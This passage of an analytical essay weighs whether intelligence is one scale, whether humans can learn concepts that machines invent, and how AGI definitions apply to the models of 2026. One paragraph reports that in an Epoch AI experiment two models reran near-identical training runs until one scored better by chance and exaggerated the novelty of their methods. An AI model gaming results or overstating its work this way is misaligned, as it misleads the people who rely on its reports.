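Even in a deep world, a single scale that ranks machines might not be able to rank humans. Suppose three models score 33, 33 and 10; 66, 66 and 20; and 99, 99 and 30 on the tasks from the earlier example. One number describes these models perfectly, and each dominates the one before it. But the human who scored 60 on all three tasks doesn't fit anywhere on their scale, and even the best model doesn't dominate the human. Real comparisons have had the same problem, because most people find simple visual puzzles easy and graduate-level science questions nearly impossible, while many models have been the other way round. An index like Epoch AI's can therefore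 show that one model is ahead of another without showing which model first surpassed people.

### Humans and chimpanzees

We don't need a single scale to recognize a very large difference in intelligence. The page *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, acknowledges that intelligence isn't one number and that progress can run into bottlenecks. It adds that animal intelligence isn't one number either, yet humans are far ahead of chimpanzees. Humans reached the moon despite the many limitations of their minds.

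Humans don't strictly dominate chimpanzees, who are much better at judging a route through the treetops. But humans would come out ahead on almost any list of cognitive tasks that wasn't designed to favor chimpanzees, so Kelly was wrong to call "smarter than humans" meaningless. A small change in the weights can reverse the order of two minds that are close, as in the three-task example, but almost no reasonable choice of weights will do so when they are far apart.

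Chilson and Schwitzgebel could fairly object to calling humans more intelligent in some absolute sense, because humans wrote the list. But the gap between humans and chimpanzees also has consequences that don't depend on any list. Whether wild chimpanzees survive now depends far more on what people decide to do with their forests than on how well chimpanzees climb.

The comparison shows that machines wouldn't have to be better than us at everything to open up a similar gap, though it doesn't show that they will. A machine far ahead of people in research, engineering, planning and persuasion could have that kind of power over us even if it couldn't fold laundry.

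## Whether human concepts set a ceiling

Chimpanzees fall behind humans partly because they can't learn most human concepts. A chimpanzee could spend its life beside a laboratory and never understand what an experiment is, even with a teacher. Machines might likewise use concepts that no human could learn. Or humans may already have crossed the only threshold that matters, in which case machines could reach ideas sooner than we do, but we could still learn any of them. The answer matters because people can check and correct a machine's work only as far as they understand it.

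### The case that people can understand anything

The physicist David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, makes the best-known case against a ceiling. He starts from the universality of computation. Any general-purpose computer can simulate any other, given enough time and memory, so a slow one can do whatever a fast one can. In a 2012 essay on the Oxford Martin School's website, Deutsch says the laws of physics allow such a computer to simulate everything that physical objects, including brains, do, so a program could in principle do whatever a brain does.

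Conversely, a person with a pencil and enough paper can carry out the steps of any program, including one that runs an AI, so a person could compute anything a machine computes.

Deutsch thinks people differ from apes, and from every program that existed in 2012, because they can create new explanations by guessing and then criticizing their guesses. He uses "AGI" to mean a program with this ability, which he would consider a person. In his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*, he argues that the ability is all or nothing, and that anyone who has it is a "universal explainer" who can come to understand anything that anyone can understand.

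The astronomer Martin Rees suggested that parts of reality may be beyond our brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch replies that if we lack only speed or memory, computers can supply it, as pencil and paper long have. If we lack something else, part of the world is inexplicable, and he thinks believing this is no better than believing in the supernatural.

Abilities sometimes become universal in a single jump. For example, once people had ten digits and a rule about their positions, they could write any whole number. Deutsch also points out that humans can explain things and apes can't, so the instructions for this ability must lie in the fairly small differences between human and chimpanzee DNA. A single change may have produced the ability.

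Deutsch's reply to Rees is weaker. "The world is explicable" could mean that everything has an explanation some possible mind could grasp, or that everything has an explanation humans could grasp. A limit on human understanding contradicts only the second claim. Dogs will never understand calendars, but that doesn't make calendars supernatural. Deutsch would answer that dogs can't explain anything, but then his whole case depends on the ability to explain being all or nothing. People who can explain many things still differ greatly in which explanations they can follow. He could attribute this to differences in time and interest, and nobody has tested whether an average person could learn general relativity given two hundred years.

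An essay posted in 2026 reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. It says that people who predict superintelligence are really describing faster processing, more memory and instant sharing of knowledge between copies. A machine with all these would be "super-equipped" rather than superintelligent, just as a crane lifts more than a person but still only lifts. According to the essay, intelligence consists of resolving conflicts under limits on information and resources. It claims there are exactly eight ways to do this, so a machine that improved itself could only get better at those eight.

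Even if the list is complete, it doesn't show that there is a ceiling, because a short list of basic operations doesn't limit what someone can build from them. Engineers can build any digital computer from copies of one kind of logic gate, and a pocket calculator and a supercomputer may differ only in the number of gates and how they are connected. If mice also resolve conflicts in those eight ways, the same argument would imply that humans are only super-equipped mice.

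The essay adds that a mathematician whose proof nobody else can follow has failed to communicate a proof, rather than produced a better one. On this view, a machine's results would not count as intelligent if nobody could explain them to humans even in principle. This makes the ceiling true by definition. But most people would call a machine intelligent if it designed drugs that reliably cured diseases, even if nobody could follow its reasons.

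### Closed minds and better minds

The philosopher Colin McGinn defended the opposite view in *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989). He calls a mind "cognitively closed" to a property if its ways of forming concepts can never allow it to grasp that property. Monkeys may be able to grasp properties that rats cannot, and humans may be able to grasp properties that monkeys cannot. A property is no less real or natural because some minds cannot grasp it.

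McGinn proposes that whatever property links the brain to consciousness is closed to humans. Introspection acquaints us with consciousness and the senses show us the brain, but neither gives us access to both. He thinks inventing theoretical concepts doesn't help, because the concepts we invent to explain what we observe in the brain will be about the same kind of thing we observe there.

Closure is a coherent idea, and Deutsch's charge about the supernatural fails because another kind of mind might find the link obvious. But McGinn's example is weak evidence that human minds are closed to anything. Problems can stay unsolved for centuries merely because they are difficult, and physicists have formed concepts, such as curved spacetime, that are very different from anything they perceive.

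In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom distinguishes three ways a mind could greatly exceed ours. A speed superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, but much faster. At 10,000 times human speed, it could do more than four years of human thinking in four hours. A collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds whose joint performance far exceeds that of any existing group. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter.

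Deutsch can accept the first two kinds, but a quality superintelligence might use concepts we can't learn. To show that quality is different from speed, the writer Vernor Vinge asked in 1993 whether a dog's mind, running very fast for the equivalent of a thousand years, would arrive at any human insight. Bostrom's evidence comes from people with specific deficits. Someone can be highly intelligent but unable to recognize faces, because this talent depends on specialized brain circuits. Bostrom infers that there could be other such talents that no human has.

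Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, tries to prove that humans can't fully understand some possible minds. A human mind has a finite number of possible states, and some possible minds have far more, so we can't have a different thought for each state of such a mind.

The arithmetic is right, but "fully" is too high a standard. Nobody understands even a cup of tea in this sense, because it has too many molecules to keep track of. We understand it through a few concepts, such as temperature, that leave out nearly all the detail. Yampolskiy also argues that some decisions have no short and exact explanation, because some data can't be compressed. But data that can't be compressed contain no pattern for a machine to find either.

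In another, more worrying example from Yampolskiy, a bank's neural network weighs a hundred facts about a loan applicant. An explanation that mentions only the two most important facts is easy to follow, but it leaves out 98 others that could have changed the decision. If the facts affect one another, so that nobody can sort them into smaller groups, a person might never see why the decision was right, even with the whole calculation on paper.

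### What "in principle" leaves out

Deutsch claims that a person could, in principle, carry out any computation. If an AI performs a trillion arithmetic operations for each word it writes, a person doing one operation a second without sleeping would need about 32,000 years to produce the first word. The person also might not understand the result. Searle described a man who knows no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese by following written rules, and argued that the man still understands none of it.

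The claim that a person could understand any explanation is also open to question. The theory's universal computer has unlimited memory, which no real computer or person has. Deutsch says we can always create more memory, and quotes Einstein's remark, "My pencil and I are more clever than I." More paper does add storage, but to reason with a concept we have to keep enough of it in mind at once, and paper doesn't enlarge working memory or lengthen anyone's life.

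Limits of this kind can turn a difference in quantity into a difference in kind. A bright six-year-old can work through a logic circuit step by step with a pencil without knowing what the circuit is for. Nobody could explain it to the child in an afternoon, but fifteen years of study would probably be enough. If a concept took a person five hundred years to learn, Deutsch would be right that humans can learn it in principle, but nobody would live long enough to do so.

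A method can be faster in principle without being faster in practice. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerned 3-SAT, a logic puzzle in which many true-or-false variables must be given values that satisfy a list of short conditions. According to the hypothesis, every method of solving these puzzles takes time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. OpenAI's method is faster in principle, but Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it amounts to trying every combination unless the puzzle has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and conditions, far more than the roughly 2²⁶⁶ atoms in the observable universe.

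The "super-equipped" argument has the same gap, because it assumes the learner has enough time and background. McGinn's claim is also about what is possible in principle, but it is much stronger than he needs for practical purposes. A mind is closed to a concept only if no amount of time or teaching would let it learn the concept, so a concept that would take a thousand years to learn doesn't qualify.

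Bostrom's argument doesn't need a claim that strong. A quality superintelligence could work with concepts that humans would learn only after centuries, and in practice people would be as helpless as if they could never learn them. He says that each kind of superintelligence could eventually build the others, so all three have the same reach in the long run. Deutsch and Bostrom could therefore both be right. Humans can extend their reach by building machines that understand more than they do, though building the machines would not give humans that understanding.

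### Whether machines form new concepts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released AI-generated results on 372 open problems in mathematics. One was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimization problems, even slightly improving on the standard approximate solutions is extremely hard. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked toward a proof for many years, and her husband, Scott Aaronson, published her first reactions in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026). The proof depends on a code, a way of writing information with enough redundancy to test it for errors. Moshkovitz wrote that the AI had invented a "completely new bizarre code" with a strange recursive construction. It differed from the "long code" and "short code" that researchers already knew.

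This is good evidence of a new concept, because Moshkovitz knew the existing ones as well as almost anyone. The code still belongs to a family that people had defined, and she suspected that a proof using a more natural code might exist. But most new concepts in human mathematics also extend a known family. Humans were also making progress on the problem, and according to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026), three computer scientists rushed out a milestone result when they heard rumors of the AI proof.

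Some mathematical results need luck or persistence more than concepts. A machine can sometimes disprove a general claim by searching through cases until it finds an exception. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 78 such counterexamples among the 372 results, or 21%. Most of the others prove or disprove something by a general argument.

Proofs that something is impossible are especially hard to explain as the product of search. In October, OpenAI's model found a way to multiply two *n*-by-*n* tables of numbers in about *n*^(9/4) steps. In November it proved that no method can do better. To prove this, it had to rule out every possible method, including those nobody has thought of, which it couldn't do by trying them one at a time. Aaronson (2026) writes in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that he had expected such a proof to be nearly as hard as settling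 P versus NP, the most famous open problem in computer science.

One day earlier, Anthropic and OpenAI had each released a proof of another impossibility. Leslie Valiant conjectured in the 1970s that a quantity called the permanent has no efficient formula built from additions and multiplications, although its close relative, the determinant, does (Aaronson, 2026, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*). The two companies' proofs gave different estimates of how large a formula for the permanent would have to be.

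The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread, shows how a new idea can depend on old ones. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, started with a combination of two ideas that worked in a much simpler case. Claude then suggested a long chain of theta lifts, an operation that turns one highly symmetric function into another. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) describes chains of about √*x* lifts for primes up to *x*, so the chain for primes up to a million would have about a thousand lifts. Mathematicians already knew about theta lifts, but Alpöge found the suggested length astonishing. Claude was using the human hierarchy of concepts, in which each concept is built from lower ones, and adding to the top of it.

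Epoch AI has found much less originality from AI models in machine learning research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which two models had to invent a better way of training a language model. Epoch AI compared their results with a method that human researchers had recently published, in which a model teaches itself from its own mistakes. Neither model had seen that paper or had internet access. Each got 3,000 hours of computing on the chips that companies use to train AI.

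OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's improvement by a generous count, but 15% after correcting for how much its method slowed training. Sol also seems to have copied the useful part of its method from earlier ones. The method from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did not improve performance. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and both exaggerated how new their methods were.

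The experiment points the other way from the proofs, but the two are not directly comparable. OpenAI and Anthropic produced most of the mathematical results with internal models, while Epoch AI tested public ones. A mathematical argument is either valid or not, so a model can discard bad ideas quickly, whereas machine learning experiments are slow and their results are noisy. The experiment also involved only one human method. Newer models that apparently remembered the paper, including GPT-6 Astra, still fell short of its results, so part of the difficulty lay in carrying out an idea rather than having one. Machines do form new concepts, but so far they do it much better where they can check their ideas exactly.

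### Whether people can learn a machine's concepts

Chess offers the most direct test. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, became far stronger than any human by playing against itself, without studying human games. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, looked inside it for concepts that chess players lack and then tried to teach them to four top grandmasters. They worked in four stages:

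1. They compared the lines of play AlphaZero preferred with worse lines it had considered, and searched for patterns in its internal numbers that distinguished the two. Each pattern was a candidate concept.
2. They used examples of each candidate to train a weaker version of AlphaZero, and kept the candidate only if the weaker version then chose better moves in new positions.
3. They removed candidates that fitted human games as well as AlphaZero's own.
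4. They asked the grandmasters to solve positions that illustrated a concept, showed them AlphaZero's moves and calculations for those positions, and then tested them on new positions with the same concept.

All four players found AlphaZero's moves more often after the lesson than before. If each had been equally likely to improve or get worse, all four would have improved one time in sixteen, so the result is encouraging but not conclusive. The players might also have learned only to consider unusual moves, without learning the concept.

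The second stage matters most for the question of a ceiling, because Schut and colleagues kept only the concepts that a weaker program could learn from examples. Their study shows that some of the best players in the world could learn some of a machine's concepts, but it leaves open whether people could learn the rest.

Computer scientists had a similar chance to catch up with a machine after the Exponential Time Hypothesis was refuted. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core method on October 16, with no human input, after writing 14 million tokens, or pieces of words. The website hosting the paper labels it "Human understanding: some parts".

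OpenAI announced its own refutation on October 26. Two days later, Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) pointed readers to follow-up proofs by Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali, which gave up some of the method's speed for a simpler argument. A month later, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass published an 18-page elementary proof. Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, quotes their statement that the main ideas are their own but that they used OpenAI's Astra extensively to study the problem and explore approaches. Within about six weeks, an argument that no human had thought of became one that a specialist could read in a day or two, and the machine also helped people understand it, much as Deutsch would expect of a better pencil.

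The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a harder case. Alpöge released it on November 20 as about 17 million lines of Lean, with no readable paper. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a much shorter proof of the same theorems in two editions (Rubinstein, 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). At ten seconds a line, the Lean release would take more than five years to read without a break, far longer than either edition of the shorter proof.

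| Version | Lines | Without a break | At eight hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 17 million | 5.4 years | 16 years |
| Shortened, readable edition | 300,000 | 35 days | 104 days |
| Shortened, compact edition | 76,000 | 9 days | 26 days |

The original would have taken much of a career, while the compact edition would take a month of working days, so the first version's length was a poor guide to how long the argument had to be. Ten seconds a line is optimistic, since a single line may rely on a theorem that takes months to learn. A shorter proof also isn't always easier to follow, which is why the readable edition is about four times as long as the compact one.

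Reading every line of a proof is also different from understanding it. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Lance Fortnow recalls that as a graduate student in 1985 he checked each step of an early manuscript by Johan Håstad, but had nothing to say when his adviser asked for the intuition behind the proof. He understood the result only years later, after helping to write a different proof, and he gave up on fully understanding some other famous human proofs. People were relying on arguments they couldn't follow long before machines produced any.

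Mathematicians have begun to work through the Riemann proof. Two days after the announcement, Rubinstein posted a 265-page guide, written with the help of three AI systems. It explains much of the argument in classical terms but leaves thirteen steps unproved. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked three AI-assisted results announced on the same day by how well people had "digested" them, and put the Riemann proof last. The first, about the equations of fluid flow, already had a readable proof. Tao's early impression was that the Riemann proof uses the full power of modern work in number theory and geometry. That makes it hard to learn, but some people already have most of the concepts it uses. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, expects mathematicians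 will probably need years to reconstruct the ideas for themselves.

So far, people have learned machines' new concepts when they have had time to try, and no known result seems permanently out of reach. The greater difficulty may be the number of results. If one team needed a month to understand each of the 372 results that OpenAI released in a single day, it would need 31 years to understand them all. Many teams can share the work, and AI can speed it up. But if machines keep producing concepts faster than people can learn them, most of those concepts will be unknown to any human, even if each one is learnable.

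### Recognizing a concept beyond human reach

A concept would be beyond human reach in practice if no one could learn it in a lifetime, however good the teaching, and closed in McGinn's sense if no one could learn it even with unlimited time and paper. A concept may still be within reach if nobody understands it yet or if its first explanation is very long. The most likely candidates for concepts beyond reach are ones like the hundred interdependent facts about a loan.

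A proof in Lean can't show that anything is beyond human understanding, because each definition in it builds, through other definitions, on a small set of basic rules that people wrote, and a person can check any single step. The proof could still depend on a concept that no one could grasp as a whole.

We could recognize a concept even if we can't have it ourselves. For example, a person who can't tell red from green can prove that other people can. They label some red and green cards on the back, shuffle them, and ask several people to sort them by color. If everyone sorts them the same way, the cards must differ in some way that the others can see. We could test a machine's concept similarly, by checking whether several machines sort new cases the same way, and whether the sorting predicts something we care about, such as which chess positions are winning.

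This would show that the machines have a concept we lack, but not that we could never learn it. To be certain that we couldn't, someone would have to try every explanation a person could read in a lifetime. The number of explanations is finite, so the search is possible in principle, but there are more than 10¹⁴¹ strings of 100 letters alone. The machine's assessment would not settle the matter either, especially since Owen and Bye found that two models had exaggerated the novelty of their work.

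The best available evidence would come from extending the study of AlphaZero. Researchers could take concepts that a weaker program learns easily from examples and spend several years trying to teach them to strong players, using the best explanations people and machines could devise. If the players learned a concept, that would prove it was within human reach. If they kept failing at concepts that successive programs learned quickly, we would have good reason to suspect a ceiling, though a better teacher might still succeed.

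## How each definition judges the strongest systems of 2026

Company executives have already announced AGI, although it is not yet known whether human understanding has a ceiling. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, ended with the words "Welcome to the AGI era." Three days later Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, credited Astra and wrote that "AGI has arrived". As AGI Society pointed out, neither man named a definition, a test or a threshold.

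Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, reads Brockman's words as a historical claim rather than the result of a measurement. The smartphone era likewise began with phones that lacked most of what phones do now. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, Brockman called AGI "this blurry thing". OpenAI once expected a moment that everybody would recognize, but none came. Brockman guessed that most people's threshold lay somewhere around the previous model, Astra or the next one. He looks, roughly, for a system that learns from its users and adapts to their needs, whether it remembers by changing its weights or by writing notes, but he gave no level at which a system would pass or fail.

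Huang had already said "We've achieved AGI" in March (Fortune, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*, 2026). His test then was the ability to create a company worth $1 billion. Fortune (2026) noted that his September post didn't mention this test. The analyst Gil Luria told the magazine that Astra could pass it in theory, but that this remains hypothetical until one person with a model, or an agent alone, builds such a business. Almost no human has passed the test, which makes it a strange measure of human-level intelligence.

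### What Astra can do

In place of the missing test, AGI Society assessed Astra against tests researchers have proposed over the years. Most of the scores come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which also gives results for rival models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

| Test | Kind of task | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | 97.6% | 87.8% |
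| OSWorld 2.0 | Operating ordinary software | 72.6% | Not given |
| Agents' Last Exam | Computer use | 59.3% | Not given |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Working through typed commands | 57.9% | 55.8% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Expert academic questions | 57.2% | 65.0% |
| AutomationBench | Professional work | 41.4% | 31.4% |

OpenAI's tables compare models only with other models, so a score of 41.4% isn't necessarily a failure, as it might be on a school exam. Few mathematicians could solve many of the FrontierMath problems, so Astra is almost certainly ahead of any individual on that test. A good office worker might score 90% or 30% on AutomationBench, so we can't say whether Astra is above or below human level there. ARC-AGI-3, the test made of small unfamiliar games, is more useful for comparing models with people because its makers also tested people.

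Neither Astra nor Fable 5.1 beats the other on every test, so even the choice of the strongest system depends on how much weight each test gets. OpenAI calls Astra the world's most intelligent model, but in the same announcement it reports that Fable 5.1 leads Astra by 65.7 to 61.2 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an aggregate score.

AGI Society also warns against adding together the achievements of several systems. Within days of the launch, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model had found the proof, and Astra formalized and verified it.

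Some older tests hardly apply to Astra. Steve Wozniak, a founder of Apple, proposed that a machine should enter an unfamiliar American home and make coffee, which Astra can't attempt without a robot. The evidence on Turing's imitation game comes from earlier GPT models. The AI researcher Toby Walsh told Information Age that there will probably never be a single test for AGI, because of the "general" in its name. A varied set of tests is still possible, if people can agree on what to include.

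Little has changed with the models released since. In Hong's trial at Epoch AI, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 still fell short of the standard for employees.

### Ten tasks and a bet

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, answered Huang within hours. According to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, he complained of "no evidence and no definitions" and said a scientific question was being taken over "by corporate fiat".

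At the end of 2024, Marcus and Miles Brundage, who had recently left OpenAI, made a bet about ten tasks. The easier ones include following the plot of a new film, learning a new video game within hours, and turning written mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. The hardest are writing Pulitzer-worthy books and Oscar-worthy screenplays, and making Nobel-worthy discoveries. Marcus and Brundage proposed that success on at least eight of the ten would be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. When Astra launched, Marcus wrote in a post reproduced in *On Progress Toward AGI* that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded on any of the ten.

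That may already be out of date. Astra's results in unfamiliar games and its work on formal proofs are directly relevant to two of the tasks, but nobody has formally judged whether it passes them.

The bar of eight also requires a machine to do at least one thing that almost no human can, because a machine that did everything on the list except the three prize-winning tasks would score only seven. Forrester similarly complains that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI, and adds that Marcus had helped to develop the well-educated-adult definition before turning to this list. Few well-educated adults would reach eight. However, Marcus and Brundage offered the bar as strong evidence of generality, so a system that falls short of it could still be general.

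### Outperforming humans at valuable work

Some definitions are based only on what a machine can get done, without specifying what intelligence is. The best known, in OpenAI's charter, refers to highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, so the decades of argument about *g* don't affect it.

It requires a way of counting work. Suppose (with invented numbers) that an economy has 30 office workers who earn $100,000 each and 70 manual workers who earn $40,000 each. A machine that outperforms every office worker but can't do any manual work is better at 52% of all work by pay but only 30% by number of workers, so it would be an AGI only if work is counted by pay.

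The value of work also changes when machines start doing it. If competition from the machine halves the office workers' pay, their share of all wages falls to 35%. The machine would then no longer outperform humans at most valuable work, although it had lost none of its abilities. Anyone applying the charter should therefore use a list of jobs and wages from a fixed date.

Others have been more specific than the charter about which humans a machine has to outperform. LEAP, a panel of experts and forecasters run by the Forecasting Research Institute, requires an AGI to beat the top 10% of experts at 90% of non-physical work, for no more than five times what a human costs. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, contrasts this with the *State of AI Report*, which predicted "AGI 2027" without defining AGI, so it is unclear how anyone will score the prediction. LEAP's median forecast was 2050, though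 the panel answered in April and May, before Astra came out.

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, use a definition close to the charter's but require a machine only to match humans at most valuable work. They also describe how much forecasts depend on the target. In one survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for unaided machines being able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Part of that 69-year gap makes sense, since people may keep doing jobs that machines could do. But different wordings of the same target can move the answers by ten to fifteen years.

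Employment figures are a poor test of whether machines meet the charter's definition, because the charter only requires them to outperform people, and a firm can take years to replace its staff with something better. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* nevertheless treats economic definitions as undecided until there is evidence that machines are replacing workers. Direct comparisons on real jobs would be more informative, and the few that exist, such as Hong's, suggest that the best models of 2026 fall short. Their autonomy is also incomplete. Astra can carry on with a task when its user doesn't answer a question, but it waits for the user before making consequential decisions.

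### Levels of AGI

In 2023, Meredith Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed replacing the single threshold with levels of performance, which they rate separately from breadth. A general system's level depends on how well it performs a wide range of non-physical tasks.

| Level | Performance required |
|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human |
| 2. Competent | At least as good as the median skilled adult |
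| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human |

A skilled adult here is one who has the skill in question. To be competent at translating Welsh, a machine has to match the median person who can translate Welsh, rather than the median person in the world, who can't translate any. This standard is sensible for a single task but very high for a whole mind. A machine that was competent at everything would have a breadth that no person has ever had, because no human is as good as the median practitioner at translation, tax law, chess, nursing and programming all at once.

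How many tasks count as a wide range matters even more. Suppose a machine is at the 99th percentile on 60 of 100 tasks and at the 20th on the other 40. It rates as a virtuoso if a level requires good performance on most tasks, but below competent if the level requires it on 90% of them, as LEAP's definition does. Today's systems are also uneven, so they can move up or down several levels depending on which threshold is used.

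According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, DeepMind placed leading language models at the emerging level, and no public system had reached the competent level, which is closest to most earlier ideas of AGI. That rating needs updating, because a model that solves nearly all the problems on FrontierMath Tier 4 is far better than an unskilled human at mathematics and many other tasks. But assigning it an overall level requires comparing it with skilled adults on a representative set of tasks. DeepMind has since proposed a taxonomy of cognitive abilities for measuring progress toward AGI, which brings its approach closer to the psychologists'.

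*Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) questions how neutral the levels are. DeepMind said it wanted a common language for comparing systems, but the choice of tasks, though it may be a good one, depends on judgments about what matters. Morris and colleagues leave out physical tasks without explaining why, although it is no harder to measure whether a machine has made coffee than whether it has written a good letter. They also want the tasks to reflect what people value besides money, even where that is harder to measure.

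### The argument in *Nature*

The most developed argument that machines have already reached human-level intelligence appeared in *Nature* in February 2026, seven months before Astra. The philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks wrote it with the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* summarizes the argument and collects philosophers' replies.

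Eddy Chen and colleagues start from a common informal definition, a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. They admit that any exact threshold would be arbitrary, but think that humans clearly have general intelligence and pocket calculators clearly don't. They argue that we judge other people's understanding by what they say and what problems they solve, without looking inside their heads. By the same standard, current language models qualify, since they pass for human in conversation and perform comparably to experts in many subjects. They add that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence.

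The commentary then answers several objections. A model doesn't need goals of its own, because an oracle that only answered questions could still be intelligent. It doesn't need a body, because we would call an alien intelligent even if it spoke to us only by radio. It can also be intelligent despite needing far more data than a child does, because a chess master who took ten years to reach a certain strength plays just as well as one who took one.

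The two masters in the chess example have equal skill, but by Chollet's definition the one who learned faster is more intelligent if both started with the same knowledge. The example therefore doesn't refute Chollet, and it convinces only someone who already thinks that intelligence consists in what a mind can do rather than in how it learned to do it.

The philosopher Daniel Story finds Eddy Chen and colleagues inconsistent about physical tasks, because they define general intelligence by the tasks humans can do but accuse critics of a bias toward humans for including tasks that involve movement. They could fix this by excluding physical tasks from their definition, as DeepMind does. Will Conner objects that the alien on the radio might be intelligent without being *generally* intelligent, if generality requires forming new goals and pursuing them as circumstances change. This objection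 is harder to answer, because Chen and colleagues accept that current models don't form independent goals.

Tim Maudlin, a philosopher of physics, argues against the claim that machines and people deserve the same test. We can usually recognize fruit in a shop at a glance, but if we knew that somebody was making convincing imitations, we would be right to look more closely. Similarly, good answers from a person are evidence of intelligence because we know roughly how people produce answers. Like Block, Maudlin points out that a gigantic lookup table could produce the same answers.

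Maudlin is right that the same behaviour can be stronger evidence in one case than in another, which is why vocabulary tests work for people but not for language models. But a lookup table is a poor explanation of the results of 2026, because somebody has to put the answers into the table, and nobody had a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture before October. Maudlin could still say that language models reach new answers by some other unintelligent process, but he would then have to explain what makes that process unintelligent, other than its being unlike ours. Legg and Hutter would also reject his premise, as their answer to Block shows.

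*Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, expands on their reply in *Nature*. They also worry that high scores come from training on test questions, and they add an experiment in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. The final ratings often agreed, but people became less confident when the evidence was thin or contradictory, while the models still gave confident answers even when told that the evidence was uncertain.

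That experiment is better evidence against general intelligence than a lookup table is, because a judge who doesn't notice thin evidence will eventually make mistakes. Other parts of the reply are out of date. It dismisses AI's mathematical successes as quick recombination of known techniques on isolated and sometimes obscure problems, a description that no longer fits AI's record in mathematics. It also cites an estimate that AI would raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years, but a 2025 economic forecast is weak evidence of what the models of late 2026 can do.

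Quattrociocchi and colleagues also appeal to Legg and Hutter's definition as the original standard that others have watered down, while criticizing definitions based on behaviour. They can't easily do both, since Legg and Hutter's definition is itself based on behaviour.

Ben Goertzel judged Astra by using it. He told Musser that it was faster than he was but did nothing he couldn't do himself, and that it lacked a creative spark. This doesn't show whether Astra is general, because it may still be unable to do many things that Goertzel can.

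### The verdicts side by side

The table below applies each definition to the best systems of late 2026. A verdict marked "inferred" follows from the definition and the evidence, but no proponent of the definition has given one.

| Definition | What it measures | Best current evidence | Do the systems match humans? | Do they surpass humans? | What is untested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General capacity, as scored by Hendrycks and colleagues | Ten mental abilities, against a well-educated adult | GPT-5 scored 57% in 2025 | GPT-5 did not; unknown for newer models | The score stops at 100%, so it can't show this | The 2026 models, especially their long-term memory |
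| Universal intelligence | Expected reward across all computable environments | People did no better than Q-learning in a small 2011 test | Probably, on a simple reference machine (inferred) | Depends on the reference machine (inferred) | People and 2026 models on a large sample of environments |
| Skill-acquisition efficiency | New skill for a given amount of knowledge and experience | Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 | Yes, at learning small games | Yes in actions used; no if all of Astra's training counts as experience (inferred) | Long, open-ended tasks |
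| Hierarchy of concepts | Building concepts out of other concepts | New constructions in the proofs of 2026 | Yes, in mathematics (inferred) | In some parts of mathematics (inferred) | Fields where ideas are hard to check |
| OpenAI's charter | Economically valuable work | Hong's trial at Epoch AI; 41.4% on AutomationBench | Not at most work (inferred) | Not at most work (inferred) | People's scores on the same tasks |
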